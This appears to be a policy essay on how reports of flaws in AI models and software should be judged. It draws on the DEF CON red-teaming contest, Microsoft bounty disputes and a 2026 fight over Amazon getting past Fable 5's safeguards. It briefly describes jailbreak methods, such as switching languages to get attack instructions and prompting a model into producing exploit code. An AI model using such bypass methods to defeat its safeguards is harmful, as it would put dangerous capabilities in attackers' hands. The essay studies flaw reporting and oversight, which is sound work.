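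McGregor and colleagues describe how this affected one participant, a security engineer. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single-prompt jailbreaks, pleased when the $50 tier rewarded them, and frustrated again when the panel withdrew that tier. After several conversations with the panel, he built more systematic demonstrations. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the organisers' total payout, including two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

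The panel's changes were sensible, but a developer with more at stake could use the same power to exclude any type of report that became expensive. Under Cattell and colleagues' process, the developer would have to change its public model card to do this, and reporters could compare the versions.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote the best single report, which he describes in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it invented the details. He submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges told him the report was promising but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote 12 more and won. The Allen Institute then added a warning about professional advice to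 the model card.

His case also shows how much a developer's goodwill can matter. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the organisers had not given to participants. A company looking for a reason to reject the report could have cited that document and called the behaviour out of scope.

The trial also supports the argument for inside knowledge. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unusually permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse but did not block the answer. Participants didn't know this. An outside judge could have seen that the jailbreaks worked, but would have needed the developer's help to work out that the setup made them easier.

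### The 2023 contest with independent judges

A panel of independent judges did score the previous year's contest, in 2023, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The AI Village ran the contest with the organisations SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Participants looked for individual prompts that would make any of several models misbehave.

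The 2023 judges were independent, but they only had to rank contestants, which is easier than ruling on a flaw. A mistake could deprive a contestant of a prize, but no developer had to accept that its model had a flaw, rate it or repair it. When AI Village planned the 2024 event, it noted that a developer could dismiss any single example as statistically irrelevant. The 2024 rulings did change a model's documentation, but they came from the developer's own side.

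### Cost and expertise

Judging AI flaws takes a lot of work. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the DEF CON judges worked nonstop all weekend to assess the reports by hand. The 200 reports were all about one model, and McGregor and colleagues think ordinary users would send more varied ones.

The cost would still be modest for a large developer. Suppose a clearinghouse received 5,000 reports a year, rejected 80% of them after a ten-minute check, and had specialists spend five hours on each of the rest. That would take about 5,700 hours and cost $1.1 million at $200 an hour, or about 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

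An appeals panel would cost less if few people appealed. Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and developers to settle the vast majority of cases directly, as they do with software. If AI led to many weak appeals, the panel could ask for a refundable deposit. Suppose a reporter would receive $10,000 if she won and lose a $500 deposit if she didn't. She would expect to gain from appealing only if she thought her chance of winning was above about 5%. With a $2,000 deposit, the threshold would rise to about 17%. A deposit that large would also keep out people who couldn't afford to lose it, so the panel might waive it for a first appeal.

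Hiring experts is harder than paying for more hours of judging. The DEF CON panel could consult legal experts who happened to be present, but it had to find out for itself whether a particular chemical formula was dangerous. Shea-Blymyer got OLMo to explain a Botox attack by switching between Japanese, computer code and Korean. The organisers then required participants to submit in English because the judges struggled with other languages, although a real attacker could use any language.

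McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports. They recommend that a developer that can't judge flaws in some field, such as medicine, consider having its model refuse requests in that field. A shared body would ease the shortage of experts because several developers could use the same virologists. But the people who know most about what AI models can do in biology may already work for or advise the developers, so the body would need rules on conflicts of interest.

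### Access to dangerous material

Longpre and colleagues warn that any system that collects unpatched flaws in one place will attract attackers. They reduce this risk by not storing reports centrally. The reporter keeps control of the report and chooses who receives it.

A body that grades reports can't avoid the problem as easily, because its experts have to see some of the reported material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would also host shared datasets of jailbreaks for developers to train their filters on. Keeping the graders' records separate from the training data would limit the damage from a theft, and specialists could read the model's answers on a secure computer.

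An appeals panel would hold far less material than a body that judged every report. If a developer received 200 jailbreak reports in a year and reporters appealed ten, the panel would see 5% of the reports. This is the strongest practical reason for judging only disputed reports, at least for biological weapons. The drawback is that nobody outside the company would check the ratings of the other reports, including those that were rated too low without the reporter realising it.

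The government process would involve more people than an appeals panel, because CAISI and the NSA would test each attack on several models and share the results across government. The NSA's staff have long experience keeping secrets, but the agency also conducts cyber operations, so some reporters might hesitate to give it a working attack.

### Who pays the independent judge

A clearinghouse funded by developers could become too friendly to them, much as a bounty platform has reason to keep its clients happy. But the funders would be rivals. If five developers each paid a fifth of the budget, any one of them could threaten to withdraw its share over a bad rating. If the clearinghouse gave in, the other four would look worse in the published comparison and would have good reason to object.

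The greater danger is in how the rubric is written, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want input from all the leading developers, and none of the five would object to a rubric that made all of them look good. Developers need to be consulted because they know how their safeguards work, but independent biologists and security engineers could have the final vote on the rubric. Lawmakers could also make the payments compulsory, so that no developer could threaten to stop paying.

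According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, CAISI's public funding is precarious, and the agency lacks the resources and powers to assess the most advanced AI threats independently. An agency in that position may depend on developers for staff and access to models even if it takes no money from them.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a US bill called FRONTIER, under which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the firms that audit AI developers remained independent of the AI industry. The office could review a clearinghouse in the same way.

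### If the developer ignores the ruling

A vendor that disagrees with an outsider's judgments can sometimes take over the outsider's job. AI Village gives the example of curl, whose maintainers disagreed with the US National Vulnerability Database's assessments of individual flaws and became a CVE numbering authority themselves. An AI developer could leave a voluntary clearinghouse just as easily.

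An independent ruling can still change the developer's calculation by making an unfair rating harder to hide. In the earlier invented example, underrating a jailbreak saved the company $4.05 million because an NDA and a hidden rubric made exposure very unlikely. If a clearinghouse published its own rating after the fix, anyone could compare the two ratings, and exposure would be almost certain. Even with a 50% chance of exposure, the expected cost would be $20 million. This works only if the public trusts the clearinghouse more than it trusts the company.

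A signed override could also help victims in court. This gives leaders a strong reason to accept the expert's view, but also a reason never to agree to the appeals system.

A workable compromise would use the programme's terms to make the independent body's severity rating and the matching reward binding, but let the developer decide when to repair the flaw. If the developer missed the deadline for a flaw of that severity, it would have to publish its reasons.

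Developers would find CAISI and the NSA the hardest to ignore, because officials could act on their assessment. Their mistakes would also do the most damage. If CAISI overrated a jailbreak and officials cut off the model, every customer would lose access, including those who used it to find and fix security flaws. A quick appeal to separate experts would reduce that risk, but CNAS's proposal doesn't give developers one.

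## What software bounty disputes show about under-rating

Software vendors have judged flaws in their own products for decades, so their record is a good test of whether companies that judge themselves rate reports too low. Most disputes don't help, because when a reporter calls a flaw critical and the vendor calls it minor, an outsider can't tell who is wrong. A dispute becomes informative when later evidence tests the vendor's first rating, such as criminals exploiting the flaw, the vendor reversing itself or a third party scoring the flaw independently.

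Several well-documented disputes of this kind involve Microsoft. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) judges reports about the company's own products and rates flaws as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical.

### Follina, a rejected report of a live attack

Office Watch's *Zero-day security hole in Word, Microsoft very slow to act* says that MSRC learned on 12 April 2022 of a Word document that attackers were already using to infect computers. The reporter was crazyman, a member of the Shadow Chaser Group, a team that tracks sophisticated hacking groups. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Leads in Exploited Vulnerabilities; Office is Latest Target* says the document targeted Russia and posed as an invitation to a job interview. MSRC closed the ticket nine days after the report as "not a security related issue".

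Opening such a document was enough to let the attacker in. Word fetched a web page from the attacker's server, a script on that page launched a diagnostic tool built into Windows, and the tool ran the attacker's commands with the victim's access rights. The attack didn't use macros, the embedded programs that criminals usually hide in Office files.

In late May another researcher, nao_sec, publicized a second malicious document, and the attack became widely known as Follina. Rapid7, a security company, notes that Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE number on 30 May and scored it 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft published a workaround the same day and a patch on 14 June. According to Tenable's *CVE-2022-30190*, Microsoft's advisory credited the group whose report the company had dismissed.

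The first ruling was therefore wrong by Microsoft's own later standard, and the delay left users exposed for longer. Microsoft released the patch 15 days after the workaround. If it had started on 21 April and worked at the same speed, it would have finished by 6 May, in time for its regular monthly update on 10 May, five weeks before the actual release. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* says that a Chinese hacking group, TA413, exploited Follina while posing as part of the Tibetan government in exile.

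Microsoft had also been warned earlier, in March 2021, when someone told the company that Office links could run code and gave examples from its Teams software. Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who named Follina, says Microsoft quietly fixed Teams that August but left the same route open in Office and Windows.

Follina is strong evidence that a vendor can badly misjudge a report, but weak evidence that vendors do so to protect themselves. Under-rating a flaw protects a vendor only if outsiders are unlikely to find out. Attackers were already sending the malicious documents to victims, and any researcher who came across one could expose the mistake, so even a company that cared only about its reputation would have accepted the report. More likely, whoever handled the report didn't understand what the document could do.

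### Azure Synapse, a flaw that Microsoft fixed and then dismissed

The dispute over Azure Synapse, Microsoft's cloud service for analysing data, is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Customers run their code on groups of virtual machines called Spark pools. Tenable, a security company, found that a user could take complete control of a machine by rewriting a script that ran with full administrator ("root") rights. It reported this and a second flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) on 10 March 2022.

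Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Synapse Analytics Privilege Escalation* gives a dated log of what followed:

| Date (2022) | What happened, according to Tenable |
|---|---|
| 18 March to 2 May | Tenable asks for an update seven times and gets none |
| 30 April | Microsoft begins patching without telling Tenable |
| 5 May | A researcher contacts Microsoft on Twitter; MSRC replies and confirms the behaviour |
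| 1 June | MSRC says the issue is patched but isn't a security issue |
| 2 June | Tenable disputes this and reaches a more helpful contact, who asks for more information |
| 3 June | MSRC sends another rebuttal and asks to see Tenable's advisory in advance |
| 6 June | Tenable closes the case; MSRC says the same day that it is a security issue after all |
| 7 June | The two sides discuss severity and still disagree |

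Tenable says in *Microsoft Azure Synapse Pwnalytics* that MSRC at first seemed to accept that the flaws were critical, then described the root-access flaw as a "best practice recommendation" and declined to pay a bounty. Tenable's chief executive, Amit Yoran, said that Microsoft changed its story only after learning that Tenable would go public. Microsoft told The Record that it had addressed the issues and that customers didn't need to do anything (*Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*).

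Denying a flaw after fixing it looks suspicious, but engineers do harden systems against things that don't count as vulnerabilities, and the people who wrote the patch may not have been the ones answering Tenable. The reversal on 6 June looks like a response to the threat of publicity, but MSRC had also received more information four days earlier, and a different member of staff had become involved. Tenable's log is consistent with all of these explanations, and choosing between them would require Microsoft's internal messages.

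Microsoft also had a respectable argument for a low rating. A customer who gains root access to machines in their own Spark pool already runs code there. The flaw becomes much more serious if it opens a way to other customers' data. Microsoft made this argument in *Vulnerability Fixed in Azure Synapse Spark* (September 2022), after the security firm Orca reported a related flaw, saying that the problem was confined to the user's own pool and exposed no customer data.

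James Sebree, the Tenable researcher who found the original Azure Synapse flaw, told Duo in *Microsoft Discloses Previously Fixed Azure Synapse Bug* that Orca had found a way around the first patch. He said Microsoft had rated the flaw Low when Tenable reported it and now rated it Important, two levels higher. The new rating is the closest thing in the case to a second opinion, though Microsoft was reviewing its own work and may have thought the bypass more dangerous than the original. Tenable had labelled its advisory Critical, so if Important was correct, Tenable had rated the flaw one level too high and Microsoft had first rated it two levels too low.

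Aaron Turner, a former member of Microsoft's security team, told The Record that he understood both sides. He thought Yoran's public criticism wasn't constructive, but wanted clearer rules for flaws in cloud services and clearer responses to the people who report them.

Microsoft said it assigned CVE numbers only when customers had to take some action, so the Synapse flaws had no public record for an outside body to score. This rule matters for AI because developers run their most capable models on their own servers, as cloud companies do with their services. When a developer repairs a filter there, customers don't have to install anything, and the reporter may be the only outsider who knows that anything was wrong.

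### When Microsoft's rating was as high or higher

Two later advisories show that Microsoft can also rate a flaw as more severe than Tenable does. In 2024 Tenable found another flaw in Synapse, in a component that stores data temporarily to speed up the service. Tenable (2024) scored it at 7.8 on the machine running the component, but suggested only Medium for the service as a whole. Microsoft rated it Important. The two scales don't match exactly, but each has four levels, and Important is one level above the equivalent of Medium.

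Later that year, Tenable reported a flaw affecting at least ten Azure services and suggested a severity rating of High. According to Tenable (2024), Microsoft rated it Important, which is equivalent to High, and paid a bounty.

| Flaw | Tenable's rating | Microsoft's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access in Synapse, 2022 | Critical | Low, by Sebree's account | Microsoft three levels lower |
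| Caching component in Synapse, 2024 | Medium for the service | Important | Microsoft one level higher |
| Several Azure services, 2024 | High | Important | None |

These are only three cases from one reporter, and Microsoft may have become more careful with Tenable after their 2022 dispute. But the advisories are more useful than the public quarrels because Tenable gave both ratings even when it had no complaint. If many reporters did the same, outsiders could count how often vendors rated flaws lower than reporters did.

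### The researcher who leaked Microsoft's flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the public release of six Microsoft flaws in 2026 as a warning to AI companies of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break good-faith commitments. A researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse began the releases in April with working attack code for BlueHammer, a flaw in Microsoft's Defender security software that lets an ordinary user take full control of a Windows computer.

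His findings were valid. *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, reports that an independent analyst, Will Dormann, confirmed that BlueHammer worked. The security company Huntress then found attackers using it from 10 April and two more of the leaked flaws from 16 April. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added all three to its list of flaws known to be under attack.

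It is unclear whether Microsoft under-rated any of the flaws. In his post about BlueHammer, the researcher said he was unhappy with MSRC's decision on his report. He later claimed that MSRC had ignored reports, withheld rewards and cut off his account. Microsoft said in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that he hadn't shared the details of the six flaws before releasing them. Microsoft credited BlueHammer to two other people, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*. He may have reported a flaw that others had already found, or he may never have reported it. A dated copy of his report and MSRC's reply would settle the question.

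In September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former MSRC employee. He said Microsoft had dismissed him and described the leaks as a protest. "They fired me for no reason, it was never about the bounties," he wrote (quoted in Burnel's *Windows Zero-Days*, 2026). He published an email in which a Microsoft vice president told him the company suspected him of sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders. He said a German labour court had upheld the dismissal. He also admitted that he had lied when he said Microsoft had sued him, according to Хакер's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026).

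Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August, before any of this came out. The six leaks came before Microsoft warned in May that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enable them, so the warning can't have provoked the leaks. Many researchers read it as a threat. Microsoft then denied that it planned legal action against people who publish security research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* (2026).

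The leaks show how much damage an aggrieved expert can do, whatever the grievance, and why one side's account of a dispute needs checking. At the time, SecurityWeek could say only that the two sides appeared to have fallen out during a vulnerability disclosure. The leaks aren't evidence that Microsoft rates reports too low, and an appeal over severity would not have helped a man who wanted his job or residence permit back.

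### Why scandals can't measure bias

Even a complete record of public disputes would exaggerate how often vendors rate flaws too low, because reporters have reason to dispute a rating that is too low but not an inflated one that earns them a larger bounty.

Suppose a vendor accidentally misjudges 100 reports in a year, rating 50 too low and 50 too high. If one in ten people whose reports were rated too low goes public, the press will cover about five cases of under-rating and none of over-rating. If a biased vendor also makes 100 mistakes but rates 80 of those reports too low, the press will cover about eight cases. The unbiased vendor would also produce eight or more about 12% of the time by chance. Counting press reports therefore can't reliably distinguish the two vendors, even though one treats the people who submit reports much worse.

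Wrong rulings are also more likely to come to light when attackers target the product. They exploited Follina within weeks of MSRC's ruling because so many people use Office. In mid-2022 more than a third of the flaws on CISA's list were Microsoft's, The Record reported, and the company supplied about 85% of the US government's productivity software. A small vendor could wrongly reject just as many reports without anyone attacking its products, so Microsoft's prominence in these disputes is poor evidence that it judges reports worse than other companies.

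Reporters and headlines can overstate a flaw as well. In September 2026 a 16-year-old who goes by Faav got into an internal Microsoft analytics system with a forged login token, because the system never checked the token's signature. TechRadar's *Open Microsoft database with 17 trillion total rows and 25,000 user accounts* reported that an estimated 17.3 trillion rows were within reach. The $5,000 Microsoft paid looks tiny next to that number, but Microsoft called the figure a theoretical estimate of storage, and Faav himself described the impact as hypothetical.

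He had still gained an administrator's access to a system meant only for staff, including a database with about 25,000 account records. Someone could reasonably argue that this access deserved a larger reward. The number of records doesn't help settle that question, because it doesn't show what an attacker could have done with the data.

### What studies of many reports can show

Surveys aren't limited to famous cases, but they measure how reporters feel about rulings, not whether the rulings were right. A review by Piao and colleagues reports that earlier research consistently found bug hunters frustrated by slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. Zheng and colleagues write that studies by Akgul and colleagues and by Barre and colleagues also identified delayed or unfair evaluations as reasons for losing motivation. Some of these complaints were surely justified. But a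 reporter who overestimates her finding will feel just as badly treated as one whose vendor underestimates it, and researchers can't distinguish the two from a questionnaire.

Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 public reports from 316 HackerOne programmes. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of the reports and rejected 1,400. The comparison of similar reports with different verdicts, mentioned earlier, covered 259 pairs.

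The reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 155 of those pairs (60%), and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 66 (25%). In the remaining 38, the two had equal reputation scores. If reputation made no difference, the 221 pairs with unequal scores should have split about evenly.

The verdicts themselves may have caused some of that gap by changing reporters' reputation scores. Zheng and colleagues took the scores from reporters' public profiles, which probably include points earned from the reports being compared. A newcomer with one accepted report and one bounty would outrank a newcomer with one rejected report for that reason alone.

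One pair of reports concerned clickjacking, in which an attacker loads a website invisibly inside another page so that the victim unknowingly clicks on it. Palo Alto Software accepted its report and fixed the problem, while Kubernetes, an open-source project, closed its report as informative because a click couldn't change anything sensitive. The Palo Alto Software reporter had 8,342 reputation points and the Kubernetes reporter had 44. Both verdicts could be correct if the two sites let visitors do different things.

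#### A closer look at the borderline cases

Zheng and colleagues also trained a language model to predict verdicts, and checked where human reviewers disagreed with it.

| | High-reputation reporters | Low-reputation reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Of reports the model rejected, share that reviewers had accepted | 59% | 31% |
| Of reports the model accepted, share that reviewers had rejected | 5% | 13% |

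The researchers concluded that reviewers are more lenient towards people they trust, but the published error rates allow a simpler explanation. They imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of reports from the high-reputation group and 79% from the low-reputation group. When nearly all of a group's reports are good, most of the reports that a model wrongly suspects will also be good.

The effect is large enough to explain the whole gap. Suppose the model made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, rejecting 4.5% of the reports that reviewers accepted and 39% of those that reviewers rejected, which are roughly the study's averages.

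- **High reputation:** Out of 1,000 reports, reviewers accept 930 and the model rejects 42 of them. Reviewers reject 70 and the model agrees on 27. Reviewers have therefore accepted 42 of the model's 69 rejections, or 61%.
- **Low reputation:** Out of 1,000 reports, reviewers accept 790 and the model rejects 36 of them. Reviewers reject 210 and the model agrees on 82. Reviewers have accepted 36 of 118, or 31%.

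Those percentages almost match the table, without any special leniency in borderline cases. Favouritism could cause the remaining difference between 93% and 79%, but so could skill, since people earn a high reputation by finding real flaws.

#### Which reports become public

The study can't show whether vendors as a whole rate reports too low, because Zheng and colleagues had only the reviewers' verdicts and so couldn't score the reports independently. A model trained on verdicts that are all one level too low will also rate reports one level too low.

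The sample also leaves out most disputes. Reviewers had accepted 86% of the public reports, whereas HackerOne put the share of valid submissions at about 25% in March 2026. Reporters and vendors choose which reports to publish, and a vendor has little reason to publish a report it wrongly rejected.

One detail in Zheng and colleagues' study supports the worry about the informative label. Their categories of reasons for rejecting reports of leaked information include one for genuine findings that the reviewer considered too minor to act on. If a reviewer underestimates the impact of a real flaw, it could therefore be counted as a rejection along with fake ones. To measure under-rating, researchers would need to randomly sample those closures and have outside engineers reassess the flaws' impact.

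The same study cites research by Ayala and colleagues on Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. Maintainers there were influenced more by how well a report was written and whether it included a working attack than by formal criteria. This suggests that their judgment was inconsistent, and it would lead them to over-rate a minor flaw that came with an impressive demonstration.

### Comparing vendors' scores with independent ones

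A direct test would compare a vendor's score with one from somebody with no stake in the result. The earlier NIST check comes close to this for the public records that HackerOne issues, and found agreement on 140 of 176 values. Bias would show only in whether HackerOne scored mostly higher or mostly lower on the other 36, as in the earlier re-rating test. If HackerOne had been lower on 27 or more of them, the odds of that happening by chance would be about one in 500. If it had been lower on 20, the result would be inconclusive.

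An independent score can also be wrong. The curl maintainers who disputed the US National Vulnerability Database's assessments know their code far better than the database's analysts do. When a vendor and an outside scorer disagree, someone still has to find out why. The less consistently experts apply CVSS, the less any single gap between scores means.

The larger problem is that NIST never sees the reports that a vendor wrongly closes. Microsoft rejected the Follina report in April but had scored the flaw sensibly by the time it received a CVE number, so NIST's data would have shown a correctly handled flaw and no record of the rejection.

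### Error, bias and who gets corrected

The record supports the claim that vendors make serious mistakes, but not yet that they systematically rate reports too low. Follina looks like incompetence. Synapse is the strongest evidence of something worse, because Microsoft patched the flaw and then denied that it was a security issue, but it is only one of the many flaws Microsoft handles. In the two later cases, Microsoft's rating matched or exceeded Tenable's.

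Honest mistakes could still make ratings too low on average, because of how bounty programmes check their work. HackerOne's clients review validated reports before paying, so they can catch ratings that are too high. When triage staff close a report, it usually gets a second look only if the reporter asks for one.

Suppose reviewers rate 50 reports too high and 50 too low. If clients then catch 25 of the over-rated reports and reporters win changes to ten of the under-rated ones, the programme ends up with 40 under-rated reports and 25 over-rated ones. This imbalance can arise without anyone acting in bad faith, but a company that knew about it and left it alone would find it harder to defend.

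Correcting a low rating also depends heavily on who the reporter is. Tenable had full-time researchers, a dated log, contact with Microsoft on Twitter and a chief executive whom journalists would quote. Tenable still needed almost three months to get Microsoft to call the Synapse flaw a security issue. In the Follina case, crazyman sent Microsoft a document from a real attack, but Microsoft accepted the finding only after a second researcher drew wide attention to the attack.

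## Disputes over the severity of AI flaws

Microsoft and Tenable argued over severity for months, mostly between themselves. In June 2026, an argument over a reported flaw in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the US Treasury Secretary within days of the model's release, and the model went offline for everyone. Anthropic, White House officials and an outside expert examined Amazon's findings and disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and even whether it was a flaw.

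### What Amazon found in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had repeatedly said that the hacking skills of this class of model were too dangerous for public release. The case for releasing Fable therefore depended on its safeguards.

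Amazon researchers stress-tested Fable in its first days. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the former HackerOne policy chief who runs Luta Security, to review, and she has given the most detailed outside description of it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model repaired the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic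 AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that such scripts could be turned into attack code.

The two accounts differ on who wrote the dangerous part. Moussouris describes people building scripts by hand, whereas Anthropic says the model produced one working demonstration. Anthropic had no reason to invent a detail that makes its safeguards look worse, so its version is probably right. But its first public statement, on 12 June, omitted that detail and mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

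### From a phone call to an export ban

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

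At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered a warning or answered a request. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

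The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the company had no warning of a national security threat before a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Politico reported that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. Sacks and Politico could be describing the same conversations, because officials who wanted the model offline would hear that argument as a refusal.

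The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally, but it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

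### Evidence that the flaw was minor

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. Less capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried at least eight models on the exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration as Fable. Amazon's results would score close to zero under the developers' shared principle that a jailbreak matters only as far as it gives an attacker more than is already available.

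Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's paper and access to the models could repeat them. A false claim would have been easy to expose, particularly for Amazon, which had the original results.

A bigger limitation is that Amazon used publicly known vulnerabilities, which may have appeared in the models' training data, and planted flaws, which may be easier to find than real ones. Even if the bypass worked just as well on difficult, undiscovered flaws, Amazon's results and Anthropic's comparison would have looked the same. The retests are good evidence that the output Amazon obtained was harmless, but weak evidence about what else an attacker could have obtained with the bypass. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no Mythos-level capabilities, but its post gives no results for harder targets.

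Moussouris agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. She also argued that the requests that worked were ordinary defensive ones, and that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for security. She set up Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

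But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years on the US expert group that won export-control exemptions for defensive security work. A company that picks its own reviewer can pick someone whose general views it already knows. This doesn't make her description of the paper unreliable, but a second reader chosen by Amazon or the government would have made it more convincing.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris said the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore useful evidence of what models can do in general and of how much defenders wanted Anthropic's back, but not of whether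 Amazon's bypass could reach further.

### Evidence that the flaw was serious

The government's account came mostly from unnamed officials, so it is harder to check. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official says that the administration checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Anthropic accepts that Amazon got past a safeguard, but Moussouris wrote that the behaviour wasn't a bypass. It is unclear from the official's remark whether the NSA judged the output dangerous or compared it with other models' output.

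Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop reports. Semafor reported that some officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor couldn't establish why officials suspected this or what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

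The government's best argument concerned the model behind Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none reached Mythos's level. On this view, a way past the safeguards is worrying even if the first output was harmless, because the next might not be. Anthropic had encouraged this view by describing Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the public.

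This also explains why officials could treat Fable more strictly than GPT-5.5, which had a broader flaw. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and no export ban followed. If the officials judged severity by the capability behind the safeguards, a broad flaw in GPT-5.5 could reasonably worry them less than a narrow one in Fable.

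However, the argument doesn't explain why the officials acted when they did, on 12 June. CNAS also reports that, according to the document Anthropic published about Fable, the same British institute had developed a jailbreak of that model within hours. It worked in single exchanges, and the institute extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had told the US government about the planned release several times, and the government hadn't objected, a source close to the company told Axios. The officials haven't explained whether they had missed the British result or thought Amazon's was worse.

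The government was not a neutral judge either. Earlier in the year it had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. In the government's favour, it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

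### Whether there was a jailbreak at all

The three main judges disagreed about both the validity and the severity of the report, as bounty programmes use those terms. Moussouris would have closed it as not applicable, because the model did what defenders need it to do. Anthropic accepted that Amazon had got past a safeguard but put the result in its lowest class. The officials treated it as critical.

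Anthropic classes jailbreaks of Fable as minor, narrow harmful or universal. Minor jailbreaks reach only into the model's safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless, while narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

A model with a wide safety margin refuses many harmless requests, which creates more ways to "jailbreak" it without reaching anything harmful. GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities without any bypass, so Amazon could not have reported a safeguard bypass in that model. A judge who counted bypasses would therefore rate the more cautious developer lower.

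However, fooling a classifier on a harmless request shows that it can be fooled, and the same weakness might let through a request the classifier was meant to stop. Someone could have tested whether it did so in this case.

### What a neutral assessor could have checked

An assessor trusted by both sides could have started as soon as Amazon had its results. The table lists five checks with estimated times, roughly in order of how long they would take.

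| Question | Test | Time needed | What the two sides offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliably does the bypass work? | Repeat Amazon's attempts and count the successes | Hours | Moussouris mentions several manual steps but gives no success rate |
| Does the output go beyond other models? | Give the same tasks to other public models | Hours | Anthropic says no |
| Does the bypass reach Mythos-level skills? | Try it on hard flaws that nobody has published | Days | Anthropic says no, without giving results; officials feared it could |
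| Does it work on other harmful requests? | Try it across the types of request that Fable should refuse | Days | Anthropic calls it narrow |
| Has an attacker used it? | Search Fable's logs | Days | Officials reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group; Anthropic says they never raised it |

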